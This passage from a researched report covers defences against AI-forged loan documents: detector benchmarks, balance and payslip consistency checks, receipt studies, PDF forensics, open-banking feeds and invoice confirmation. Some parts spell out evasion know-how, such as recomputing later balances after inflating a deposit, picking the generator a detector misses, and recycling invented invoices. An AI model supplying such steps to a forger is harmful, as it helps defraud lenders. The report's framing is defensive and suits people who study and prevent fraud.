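Supporters of detection software can reply that most of these tests used detectors trained on photographs or conventional forgeries, so their failure on AI-made documents is unsurprising. Wu and colleagues make a similar point, citing earlier work in which detectors trained on AI-made text edits could find such edits. They set aside 3,249 of their own forgeries for training but did not train a detector on them.

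Fu and colleagues trained a detector to tell 46,000 photos of real documents from copies made by passing each photo through a component of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image model. They then compared it with nine existing detectors on 27,000 images created or edited by 13 newer AI generators. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The new detector averaged 85.3 percent accuracy, compared with 70.2 percent for PROBE, the best existing detector. Part of the gain came from examining the areas with the most text, and training on documents added another 6.2 points.

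The new detector had not trained on images from any of the 13 generators, so the result is a fair test of whether the gain carries over to unseen ones. It did for most. The document-trained detector beat PROBE in 13 of the 17 tests, but the size of the gain varied enormously:

| Test | PROBE's accuracy | Document-trained detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed documents edited with FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
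| Whole documents from GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Whole documents from Nano Banana 2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Photographed documents edited with Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Electronic documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Electronic documents edited with Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 70.2% | 85.3% |

The detector's false positive rate matters more to a lender than its accuracy, and the published results allow an estimate. On photographed documents edited with two of the other generators, the new detector was 99.5 percent accurate. Half the test images were genuine, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1 percent of them. The description of the data implies that all ten tests of this kind used the same genuine images and the same cut-off. If so, the detector caught about 82 percent of the edits on average.

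If 1 document in 1,000 is fake, such a detector would flag about 82 of the 100 fakes in a batch of 100,000, along with at most about 1,000 genuine documents. At least 1 flag in 13 would be right, compared with 1 in 86 for DDA. That is a large improvement, and some lenders could manage the workload. But the 82% catch rate is an average across generators. The same calculation suggests that the detector caught only about a fifth of the edits made by Nano Banana 2, and a forger could choose to use that generator.

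Results are worse for electronic documents, which were never printed or photographed. Many bank statements and payslips reach lenders in this form. On electronic documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit, the document-trained detector had an AUC of 0.992, so it rated almost every forgery as more likely to be fake than almost every genuine file. Its accuracy was only 65.6 percent because the cut-off was in the wrong place, and resetting it on a few sample files might fix this.

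No cut-off score would fix the detector's results for Nano Banana 2. Its AUC was 0.133, far below the 0.5 of pure guessing, so it usually scored the genuine file as more suspicious than the forged one. A lender can't just reverse the scores, because the detector ranks Qwen's edits the right way round. The detector may fail on Nano Banana 2 because it was trained only on camera photos, which look nothing like a genuine electronic page with a perfectly clean background.

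Others have tried to train detectors that work on images from any generator. For *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection covering many generators and languages, and designed a detector to find traces that all generators share. *Venus-DeFakerOne* reports a high benchmark score on images from GPT-Image-2, which also shows that images from a recent generator can be detected. If that benchmark consists mostly of ordinary pictures, the AIGDoc pilot results suggest that accuracy would be lower on financial documents.

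Even for the best detectors, strong results on one set of images don't guarantee strong results on another. Korshunov (2025) describes a contest to detect manipulated identity cards in which only six teams beat the TruFor detector. A team from Sun Yat-sen University won by a wide margin on the main test set, but a different team came first on a private set of images.

Generators also change faster than the tests. OpenAI has released newer image models since the GPT-Image-2 tests, and a detector's score on last spring's generator may not hold for this winter's. A lender considering a detector could ask the vendor to run it on two sets of files. The first would be several thousand statements the lender obtained directly from banks, so any flag would be a false alarm. The second would be forgeries the lender made with the latest editing tools from the kinds of files its applicants send.

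## Checking a document's contents for contradictions

Consistency checks compare the facts in a document with each other and with the applicant's other papers, so they can expose an edit that left no trace in the image. A forged bank statement may look perfect, for example, but list transactions that don't add up to the balance, or give one account number on the first page and a different one on the third.

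### One altered deposit

The running balance is the most useful thing to check on a bank statement. Each balance must equal the previous one, plus any deposit, minus any withdrawal. For example, if a forger raises a salary deposit from $2,100 to $4,100 but leaves the balances unchanged, the balance after that deposit will be $2,000 too low.

| Entry | Genuine statement | Only the deposit altered | Later balances recomputed |
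|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 3 September, rent | −900, balance 350 | −900, balance 350 | −900, balance 350 |
| 15 September, salary | +2,100, balance 2,450 | **+4,100**, balance 2,450 | **+4,100**, balance **4,450** |
| 20 September, groceries | −180, balance 2,270 | −180, balance 2,270 | −180, balance **4,270** |
| 28 September, car loan | −420, balance 1,850 | −420, balance 1,850 | −420, balance **3,850** |

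If the forger changes only the deposit, the salary line no longer adds up, because $350 plus $4,100 is $4,450 and the statement shows $2,450. Every other line still adds up, so a reader who checks only a few lines may miss the error, but software that checks them all will find it.

In the last column, the forger has removed the contradiction by adding $2,000 to every balance from 15 September onwards. This took four changes instead of one. The forger must also correct any monthly totals and, if the lender wants two months of statements, carry the extra $2,000 through October. A spreadsheet can make these changes in seconds. Alternatively, the forger could add a fake $2,000 withdrawal on 16 September, which would return the balance to its true level, so the rest of the statement could stay as it is.

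Some traces of an altered balance are easier to overlook. A statement may still show a fee for falling below a minimum balance in a month when the account supposedly never held less than $3,000, or interest that fits the original balance better than the altered one.

### Facts that should match

Payslips have similar constraints. US employers generally withhold 6.2 percent of pay for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare. A forger who raises monthly pay from $4,000 to $5,000 must also raise the Social Security deduction from $248 to $310 and the Medicare deduction from $58 to $72.50, then change take-home pay, year-to-date totals and bank deposits to match. Dates offer another test, since few employers pay staff on a public holiday and no bank issues a statement before the period it covers has ended.

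A company's financial statements also have to agree with one another. For example, the closing cash on the cash flow statement should match the cash on the balance sheet. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether language models detect errors of known type and size that researchers planted in such statements, and includes error-free statements to reveal false alarms.

False alarms matter because genuine documents often contradict each other. Some health insurance premiums reduce the pay on which an employer calculates Social Security, so a genuine deduction can be below 6.2 percent of gross pay. People also split their salary between two accounts or move house between the dates of two documents.

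The checking software can also misread the page. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that reading a withdrawal as a deposit can make a genuine statement's running balance appear wrong. If scanned statements had 60 lines with 11 digits each, and the software misread one digit in a thousand, almost half of the genuine ones would contain at least one misread digit. A lender can avoid most of these errors by asking for the original PDF, from which software can usually copy the numbers directly.

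Honest people also make mistakes. The figures in an invoice that Lonkar invented as an illustration add up correctly, but the tax is 17.7 percent of the taxable amount, while India's usual rate is 18 percent. A strict checker would have flagged it.

### Receipts with wrong totals

In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues published GPT4o-Receipt, a test of how well people and AI models recognise AI-made receipts. It contains 935 fakes, plus 300 real receipts from two public collections. GPT-4o wrote the text of each fake, including eight to ten items, a subtotal and 8.25 percent tax, and GPT-Image-1 drew it as a photo of a paper receipt.

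Five AI models were instructed to check the sums, tax, address and items in each receipt image, rate its visual realism from 1 to 5, and decide whether it was AI-generated. Thirty people also rated the realism of about 100 images each.

The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged receipts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake receipts that the detector flags).

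F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An equivalent way to calculate F1 is to double the number of fakes caught, then divide by that doubled number plus all the errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 909 fakes, missed 26 and wrongly flagged 21 real receipts, so its F1 was 1,818 / (1,818 + 26 + 21), or 0.975.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
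| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| People, inferred from their ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 |
| Calling every receipt fake | 100% | 100% | 0.862 |

Grok 4 labeled nearly every receipt fake, including 90.3 percent of the real ones, and still got an F1 score of 0.873. High scores were easy to get because three-quarters of the images were fake. If only 1 receipt in 100 were fake, Claude Sonnet 4, at its error rates in this test, would flag 97 fake and 693 genuine receipts out of 10,000, and its F1 score would drop to about 0.22.

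The human score isn't directly comparable with the others, because nobody asked the thirty raters whether a receipt was fake. They rated each receipt's appearance, typically in 14 seconds, so they had no reason to add up the prices. The researchers then counted any rating of 3 or lower as "fake".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that arithmetic errors gave most of the fakes away. Claude Sonnet 4 reported a wrong sum in 97.2 percent of the fakes and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.9 percent. This fits the way GPT-Image-1 draws numbers, but the evidence is weaker than these rates suggest. The rates come from the models' own reports, and the researchers had no independently checked sums to compare them with. They also published rates only for fakes, so it is unclear how often the models reported wrong sums in real receipts.

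Claude Sonnet 4 judged 97.2 percent of the fakes to be AI-generated, reported wrong sums in 97.2 percent, and rated the realism of 97.2 percent at 3 or lower. Because these percentages are identical, the model may have based all three answers on one overall judgment.

The researchers also estimated how well the models would detect fakes if forgers made no arithmetic errors, by discarding detections based on arithmetic alone. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 fell only to 0.918, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 0.840, because the models still caught many fakes from other clues, such as implausible addresses.

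Even if wrong sums did expose these receipts, that clue may disappear with models newer than GPT-Image-1, as Zhang and colleagues expect. In one test by Hong and Zhou, image models read a passage and answered questions that needed only simple steps, such as counting or adding. GPT-Image-2 got 83 percent right, close to the 87 percent GPT-5.2 got in ordinary text. A forger with an older model can calculate the total separately and redraw the receipt until the numbers are correct.

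Language models may still judge receipts well for other reasons. In the study of legal evidence by Tan and colleagues, which used newer image generators, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified about 90 percent of receipts and similar documents, its best category. It flagged none of the 20 genuine ones, so it must have caught about 106 of the 120 fakes. However, the researchers used whatever image each generator produced, while a forger would choose the best of several.

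### What three loan reviewers noticed

In an October 2026 study, Ren and colleagues hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, and gave each of them the loan papers of one fictitious applicant. Together, the three packages contained the 134 PDFs that AI agents had forged from 47 originals. The reviewers knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files. They marked each file as clear, suspicious or lacking information, and explained why. One reviewer left out two files, so there were 132 judgements.

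The researchers then compared each explanation with the original document. Only 14 judgements (10.6 percent) cited a real sign of the edits, and all 14 concerned an account or taxpayer number that didn't match.

| Mismatched numbers | Judgements | Cited a real sign of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers were much better at spotting mismatches within one file than mismatches between two. No one noticed that the account numbers on the payslips did not match those on the bank statements. Comparing files is tedious for a person, but software can easily list every account number in a package and show where they differ.

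The reviewers' other suspicions were misplaced. In seven of the 14 successful judgements, the reviewer also thought the statement looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statement had the same shaded bands. Reviewers suspected another three files only because of features that were also in the originals, such as an account that really was empty.

The 10.6 percent figure comes from only three reviewers, so it is a weak guide to how underwriters in general would do. All the files were forged, so the study did not measure how often the reviewers would have doubted genuine ones. One reviewer later reported a labelling mistake and changed 18 labels from suspicious to clear, and the results use the corrected labels. The reviewers were paid $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or at most about four minutes per file. A lender's own staff might look harder, and could normally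 ask the applicant questions.

Scam.ai, the detection company behind the study, has an interest in such findings, but comparing account numbers requires no specialised technology. A forger who replaced each number consistently would have left the reviewers none of these clues.

### Rules that a language model writes

A lender can turn its staff's knowledge into automatic rules, but someone has to program them. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the programming. They worked on a system for checking passports, driving licences and similar documents, using data from a German state police force.

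Experts had already written 35 rules for the system. A simple one rejects an issue date in the future. Others check that the issue date was a working day in the issuing country, or that no other document in the database has the same number. The most elaborate tests whether the numbers on all documents of one type rise with their issue dates. If they do, a high number on an early document is suspicious.

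The researchers trained two small models on the system's code and the experts' rules, then had them write code for new rules described in plain words. Each model tried each of 20 rules five times, and an attempt succeeded only if the program's output exactly matched that of a correct version. The best success rates were 26 percent on the easier rules and 30 percent on the harder ones. After the researchers corrected one frequent coding mistake, the best rates rose to 44 and 50 percent.

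These scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The models had to run on a single graphics card because the police data could not leave the premises, and today's best models write far better code. Code has an advantage over a model's direct verdict because an expert can read the rule before using it and explain to an applicant why it raised a warning. But the researchers supplied the idea for each rule, so the test didn't measure whether a model could think of useful rules by itself.

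When rules are easy to apply, a lender might also use too many. If each of 35 rules wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine documents, independently of the others, about 30 percent of genuine documents would be flagged at least once. Schmidberger and colleagues treat a warning as a prompt for an expert to look more closely and stress that the document may still be genuine.

### Inside the PDF file

Besides its metadata (the hidden record of which program made the file and when), a PDF can preserve the history of an edit.

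*A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) describes how a program can save a change either by rewriting the whole file or by adding the change at the end and leaving the earlier content in place. In the second case, a lender with the right software may be able to recover the original salary that the forger replaced. A forger can prevent this by rewriting the whole file.

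Another check compares the text stored in the file with the text on the displayed page. Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026), in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, used it on a falsified French sick-leave certificate. The page showed one doctor's name, but the file still contained another underneath. Their software gave the certificate a risk score of 54 out of 100. It also gave 33 to an unaltered letter, mainly because the letter lacked a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

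Such signs are easier to interpret alongside genuine files from the same issuer. Software by El Jakani and colleagues makes this comparison, and it learned one issuer's habits from 20 files. When a forger changed a date and then restored the original metadata, the software caught the forgery because the editing program had added its own font. It missed the most careful forgeries because the forger had reused a font already on the page.

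Once a lender has collected genuine files from an issuer, comparing a submitted document with them takes under a second and doesn't involve the issuer. But an applicant who banks with the issuer also has genuine files, and can check a forgery against them before submitting it. Honest applicants can also fail the test. For example, an applicant might use a free website to merge three statements into one file, and the website may replace the bank's metadata with its own.

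### What a forger can test first

If a check uses only the submitted papers, the forger can run it before the lender does. An AI agent that can edit a statement can also add up its columns, compare account numbers and correct whatever fails. Checks are harder to evade when they use information the forger can't easily get, such as whether another applicant has already submitted the same payslip number, or the dates on which an employer paid its other staff.

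Agreement among documents is weak evidence that they are true. *DocShield* (2026), which combines visual clues with contradictions in the text, found in tests that the text alone could not guarantee accurate detection. Some misleading documents contain no contradictions, such as an invoice for goods that nobody ordered or a genuine bank statement that shows staged deposits.

These checks are still worth running because they cost little and many forgers are careless. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 loans, 45 of the 50 dishonest applicants had passable statements and the lender made only $15,000. If consistency checks stopped 15 of those 45 and also turned away 10 honest applicants, the lender would avoid $90,000 of losses and give up $3,000 of profit. But 30 of the 50 dishonest applicants would still pass, so passing the checks would multiply the odds that an applicant was honest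 by only about 1.6.

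## Getting bank, pay and tax records directly from the source

A lender can read an applicant's records where the bank, payroll firm or tax office keeps them, instead of inspecting the applicant's papers. This source verification used to mean posting a form to the bank and waiting for a reply. Now, with the applicant's permission, the lender's computer can often read the account itself, through what is called a direct feed. Open banking is the technology and rules that let customers share their account data this way.

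### How a bank feed works

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan and the lender wants to see her current account. The usual steps are:

1. The lender's website lists what it wants to read, say balances and 12 months of transactions, and for how long. She agrees and picks her bank from a list.
2. Her browser opens the bank's own website or app. She signs in there with her password and a second check, such as a code on her phone. The lender sees neither.
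3. The bank shows her the lender's request, and she approves it for one account.
4. The bank sends her browser back to the lender's site with a one-time code that soon expires.
5. The lender's computer sends that code to the bank, together with proof of the lender's own identity. In return it gets an access token, a long random string that stands for this one permission (read-only, this account, until this date).
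6. The lender's computer sends the token with each request, and the bank returns the balances and transactions as data. This can continue until the permission expires or she withdraws it.

Her browser carries the code but not the balances, so she has no file to edit, and even a very good image model wouldn't help her. If she alters the code, the bank rejects it.

Few lenders connect to every bank themselves. In the United States, they usually use data aggregators, companies that connect to many banks and pass the data on, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). The lender then has to trust that the aggregator connected to the real bank.

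Screen scraping, an older method, doesn't use a token. The customer gives a third party her username and password, and its software logs in as her and copies the data it finds. This also protects against forged statements, because the numbers come from the bank. But the password may give the third party full access to her account, including payments. Banks are moving away from scraping, though it remains common in the United States, according to a law firm's review, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026).

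### Payroll, tax and audit confirmations

Lenders can get payroll data in two ways. An applicant can sign in to her payroll account and let a service read her pay records, much as she would with a bank account. Or the lender can pay to search a database that employers send payroll data to. The best-known American one is The Work Number, which Equifax owns.

An American borrower signs Form 4506-C to let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) send a tax transcript, a summary of the main lines of a filed return, to a company acting for the lender. The lender can compare the transcript with the return the borrower supplied. A self-employed person's transcript shows only what that person told the IRS, perhaps more than a year ago. The IRS can also supply the wage figures that employers reported, which do not depend on what the borrower says.

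An auditor who wants to check a company's cash asks the bank in writing to confirm the balances, any loans and any assets pledged on a particular date. The company authorises the bank to answer. Under ISA 505, the international standard on these confirmations, the auditor must control the exchange by choosing whom to ask, checking the address, sending the request and having the bank reply directly. The reply covers only that date, so a company could borrow $5 million on 30 December and repay it on 2 January, and the bank would truthfully confirm a 31 December balance that included the money.

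### What a feed leaves open

A bank feed shows what entries the bank had on record for an account when the lender read them, and that someone able to sign in agreed to share them. It does not show who supplied the money or whether the person who signed in was the applicant.

| Problem | Why the feed looks normal | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed money | A friend's loan raises the balance just as savings would | A longer history, or asking about large deposits |
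| Circulated money | The same cash comes back every month labelled as salary | Matching payments out, or a check on the employer |
| Undisclosed accounts | The applicant connects only the account that looks good | A credit report, or an account with no rent or food spending |
| A mule's account (someone lends or sells the use of it) | The account is genuine and its owner's finances are sound | Comparing the account holder's name with the verified identity |
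| A stolen login | The bank accepts the right password from the wrong person | The same name check, unless the thief has stolen the identity too |

Staging income takes time. Suppose an applicant has $4,000 and a friend with a registered company. The company pays him a "salary" of $4,000, he returns it in cash, and the company pays it again the next month. Fannie Mae requires statements covering two months for a home purchase, which would take two payments of the same $4,000 to stage. The American consumer-data rule of 2024 covers 24 months of transactions, which would take two years to stage. A lender that reads the longer history therefore makes the deception slower, but an honest applicant who changed jobs in the spring will also lack two years of matching pay.

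Christa Malkin of the Australian broking group AFG told Martin that data from the source can show the figures are genuine but still leave out part of the applicant's story. She said only careful questioning exposes salary staging.

### When the applicant controls the channel

Source verification fails if the applicant can answer in the source's place. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, hid his theft of customers' money for nearly twenty years with bank statements he forged using a scanner, Photoshop and a printer. When auditors and regulators wrote to his bank to confirm the balance, their letters went to a post office box he had opened, and he sent the replies himself. In July 2012 the industry's self-regulator moved to electronic confirmations that went directly to the bank. The firm had reported more than $220 million of customers' money,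 but the bank held about $5 million.

Auditors can be misled even without a false address if they don't ask the bank directly. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years accepted documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion. The alleged envelope trick at GameOn's bank branch was a smaller version of the same problem.

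A lender can prevent this kind of substitution by finding the bank's address independently, or by connecting through an aggregator that keeps its own list of banks. But even when the lender reaches the real source, the records there can be false. Blake Buchanan, who runs Specialist Finance Group, another Australian broking group, told Martin that some would-be fraudsters buy payroll software subscriptions to produce "legitimate" payslips. A direct feed from that payroll system would match the payslip, because the same person entered the data for both.

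A lender should also ask who writes the record. A bank adds entries to its ledger when money moves. A payroll record contains whatever the employer entered, so it is good evidence about a nurse at a large hospital but poor evidence about someone whose relative owns the company. A tax return contains whatever the taxpayer declared, but overstating income means owing more tax, at least until the taxpayer files an amended return to claim the money back. Buchanan's remedy for the payroll trick is to compare sources, such as the payslip with the bank account and the tax office's records.

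### Whether feeds improve lending

Feeds very likely save time, since a bank's computer can return records in seconds and a posted form takes days. Their effects on fraud and default are harder to establish, because researchers have mostly studied whether account data predicts repayment or widens access to credit, rather than whether it stops forgers.

In 2019 the American research group FinRegLab published the best-known study of whether bank account data predicts loan repayment. It examined data from six non-bank financial companies and found that account measures such as balances and cash flow generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and that the two worked better together. The study is good evidence that bank records are useful to a lender, but it doesn't show that getting them directly from the bank is better, because a genuine paper statement contains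 the same records.

In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Rachel Nam studied loan applications to a large German online lender that let applicants choose whether to share their account data. Sharing raised the chance of approval and lowered the interest rate. The approval gains were largest for people with low credit scores, and riskier borrowers were more likely to share. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues found that British open banking helped small businesses start borrowing from new online lenders. Their model also predicts that customers who are expensive to serve, or who prefer to keep their data private, may pay more.

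The closest evidence on false income, *Liar's Loan?* (2014) by Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, predates feeds. It analysed loans that a large American mortgage bank made between 2004 and 2008. Loans made with little documentation fell into arrears more often than fully documented ones, and the paper estimated that falsified income might account for about half of the gap. If forging a statement is now about as easy as making an unsupported claim was then, the arrears rate on documented loans may rise towards that of undocumented ones, and feeds could prevent part of that rise. The study can't show how much, because it compared levels of documentation rather than documents with feeds, and it covered a housing boom and crash.

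A fair test would randomly assign one lender's applicants for similar loans to either connect a feed or upload statements, then compare the loans approved under each method. Comparing applicants who chose their own method would make feeds look better than they are, because a forger given the choice will upload.

The earlier invented example shows how much that choice matters. The lender has 950 honest applicants and 50 dishonest ones, and 45 of the dishonest ones have passable statements. It makes $15,000 if it approves everyone with a passable statement. Suppose it now lets applicants connect their accounts to a feed instead of uploading statements. Of the honest applicants, 760 connect and 190 upload. Of the dishonest ones, 5 connect accounts with staged deposits and 40 upload forgeries.

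| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest | Profit if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected an account | 760 | 5 | 0.7% | $198,000 |
| Uploaded a statement | 190 | 40 | 17.4% | −$183,000 |

If the lender approves both groups, it still makes $15,000. The feed helps only if the lender treats the uploads differently, for instance by asking the banks to confirm those 230 statements. Refusing all 230 would also stop the losses, but it would turn away 190 honest people.

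Nam's finding that riskier borrowers share their data more readily is consistent with this. A borrower with a weak credit score but a healthy bank account gains by giving the lender direct access to it, while one who forged a statement does not.

### The law in December 2026

Whether a lender can get a feed depends largely on whether the law obliges the bank to provide one.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Must banks share business accounts? | May banks charge for basic access? |
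|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Payment Services Regulations 2017, plus a competition order covering the nine largest banks | Yes, payment accounts | No |
| European Union | Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | Yes, payment accounts | No |
| Australia | Consumer Data Right | Yes | No |
| United States | 2024 rule under section 1033, which the regulator may not enforce | No | The rule forbids it, but banks now negotiate fees |

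In Britain, a firm that reads customers' accounts must be authorised by or registered with the Financial Conduct Authority, and must ask customers to reconfirm their consent every 90 days. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up similar schemes for other kinds of data.

Since 2018, the EU's PSD2 directive has given licensed firms access to payment accounts, but mostly not to savings, investments or mortgages. A new directive and a regulation, which contains the open-banking rules, will replace it. Negotiators agreed on the package in November 2025, and the final texts came out in April 2026. It still awaited adoption in June, according to *PSD3 & PSR for Developers* (2026). Most of the package should apply about 21 months after it enters into force. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that it would apply from the first half of 2028.

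A separate EU proposal on financial data access, known as FiDA, would cover more of people's and companies' finances. Talks stalled in June 2025, and the European Commission proposed changes in April 2026 to restart them (Projective Group, *FiDA back in motion*, 2026). The definition of a customer under negotiation in 2025 included companies, though the Commission suggested excluding large ones (Simmons & Simmons, *FIDA Tracker*, 2025).

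Australia began its Consumer Data Right with the biggest banks in 2020. A firm generally needs accreditation to receive the data, but customers can also have it sent to certain professionals, including mortgage brokers. Brokers and lenders still use other routes, such as services that retrieve statements from online banking. The scheme does not cover the tax office's records.

#### The American dispute over fees

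Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives American consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other firms, to share 24 months of transactions from credit cards and ordinary consumer accounts, free of charge. Each authorisation would have lasted a year, so a lender monitoring a longer loan would have had to ask the borrower again.

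Two banking associations and a Kentucky bank sued the day the rule came out. On 29 October 2025 a federal court paused the compliance dates and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it, though the text is still in the federal code. The CFPB sent a replacement to the White House for review on 6 August 2026, and it was still there in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide by Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services.

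Meanwhile, data sharing continues under contracts, and at least 100 million American consumers had authorised it by 2024. JPMorgan Chase reportedly told aggregators that it would start charging them, partly because many of their requests relied on permission that customers had given once, when opening an account. In September 2025 it announced an agreement with the aggregator Plaid that includes prices, which neither company has published. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks argue that fees help cover the cost of the service and are normal for this kind of data access in other industries, while financial technology companies argue that the law forbids the fees and that they would weaken competition.

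The CFPB apparently intends to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. This may matter less to lenders than to budgeting apps, because a lender deciding on a car loan might read the account once, while an app may read it every day. But if the free allowance applied to an aggregator's total requests, and not to each customer's, lenders would pay too. A fee of a few dollars would be small beside the $6,000 that a dishonest borrower cost in the invented example, though screening 100 applicants would cost 100 times as much. Another lawsuit is likely whatever the CFPB decides. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) cites experts who expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

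#### Business accounts

The American gap is widest for business lending. The 2024 rule defines consumers as natural persons, so a wholesaler borrowing against its invoices could not use it to make its bank share its records. Two bills in the New York legislature would extend access to small-business accounts and ban fees. Both were in committee in June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and Bloom Credit still listed them there in October.

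Without such a law, a lender can still make a feed a condition of the loan and rely on whatever connection the company's bank offers, or require the company to keep its account with the lender. But the company's choice of bank then limits the evidence the lender can get. A British lender can count on a feed from almost any business current account, though it still has to find out how many accounts the company has. A customer payment in the feed shows only that someone paid, and unpaid invoices do not appear at all.

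### Privacy, coverage and the companies in the middle

A feed gives a lender far more information than it needs. Two months of transactions are enough to check a salary, but two years may reveal medical bills, donations and a divorce. Applicants can refuse, but their consent means little if they would be denied the loan for refusing. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, joined other organisations in asking the CFPB to keep the 2024 rule's protections, which limit a company to data that is "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer asked for.

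Lenders can also ask for a summary instead of the full transaction history. An aggregator could read the account and return only the average monthly salary, and Australia's scheme already lets accredited firms share some summaries of this kind. The lender can't see the payments behind the average, so it depends on the aggregator to notice if the "salary" is then withdrawn in cash. A compromise would be to give the lender only the salary deposits and any transfers that match them.

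Some customers' records are unavailable even where banks are willing to share them. Shah (2026), in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, points out that identifying customers by username and password excludes people who don't bank online. Smaller banks may find the connections expensive to build and maintain, and the 2024 rule would have exempted the smallest. Applicants without digital records will need another way to be verified.

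Bank, pay and tax records can't verify every document. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026), the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak describes borrowers who use AI to fake loan estimates, the forms that set out a lender's terms, and show them to brokers as proof of a better offer. No bank account or tax record would show whether the rival lender made that offer.

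The last objection is that if thousands of lenders read accounts through the same few aggregators, a breach at one of them exposes many customers. A fault or successful attack at an aggregator could also send false data to all the lenders that use it at once, whereas a forged statement deceives one lender at a time. The 2024 rule did not change how liability for such failures is divided, so lenders have to settle that in their contracts, along with their right to audit the aggregator.

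Prices are a related risk. An aggregator that has to pay banks more may charge lenders more, and a lender with only one connection has little room to bargain. That lender can sign up with a second aggregator or keep the posted form as a backup, since the form doesn't need an aggregator.

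## Confirming that invoices and collateral are real

A bank feed can confirm how much money is in an account, but no institution keeps a comparable record of unpaid invoices. The borrower writes the invoice, and whether anyone owes the sum depends on what the customer ordered, received and accepted. The customer may have returned half the goods. The borrower may also have sold the same invoice to another lender, and the customer might not know.

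| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the customer accept the bill? | The customer |
| Did the goods leave, and did they arrive? | The carrier, the warehouse or the customer |
| Does anyone else have a claim on the invoice? | Other lenders, or a registry where one exists |

### How invented invoices increase a loan

Suppose a parts distributor reports $10 million of eligible receivables and its lender advances 80 percent, so the distributor can borrow $8 million. The remaining $2 million is the lender's cushion against returns and customers who fail to pay. If $3 million of the invoices are fake, the real ones would have supported only $5.6 million of credit. If the distributor borrows the full $8 million and collapses, the lender loses at least $1 million even if the real customers pay all $7 million they owe.

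The cushion can also hide a smaller fraud. If only $2 million of the invoices were invented, the genuine ones would still cover the whole loan, and the lender might never find out.

Invented invoices usually drop out of the borrowing base after 90 days, so the distributor has to make old ones look paid and replace them. With $100,000 of spare cash, it can pay it to the lender in the name of an invented customer, submit new invented invoices for $100,000 and borrow the money back. Doing this 30 times in 90 days renews the whole $3 million. At $10,000 per invoice, that takes about 1,200 false invoices a year, plus matching orders and delivery notes. People used ChatGPT to produce this kind of paperwork in bulk in the Minnesota billing frauds.

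### Asking the customer

The most direct check is to ask the customer whether it owes the money, using contact details the lender found itself. According to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private credit firms divided on fraud response as high-profile collapses pile up*, the lenders to Bankim Brahmbhatt's companies allege that someone faked customers' emails, and they learned of the problem only when an employee of one lender noticed something odd about an address.

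If customers always replied to requests to confirm their invoices, a lender would need to check only a small sample. When 30 percent of invoices are invented and the lender picks 20 at random, the chance of picking only genuine ones is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than 1 in 1,000. But many customers ignore these requests. If half the real customers don't answer, an honest borrower's 20 requests will produce about 10 silences, and a dishonest borrower's will produce about 13. That difference could be chance, so the lender has to check each unanswered invoice some other way. Asking customers to reply only if something is wrong is even less useful, because an invented customer never objects.

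Real customers can also mislead a lender if they are part of the fraud or have the same owner as the borrower. An honest customer who confirms a debt does not know whether the borrower has pledged it elsewhere. In England, the confirmation request can also strengthen the lender's claim, because when a borrower assigns one debt to two lenders, the lender that notifies the customer first generally ranks ahead of the other.

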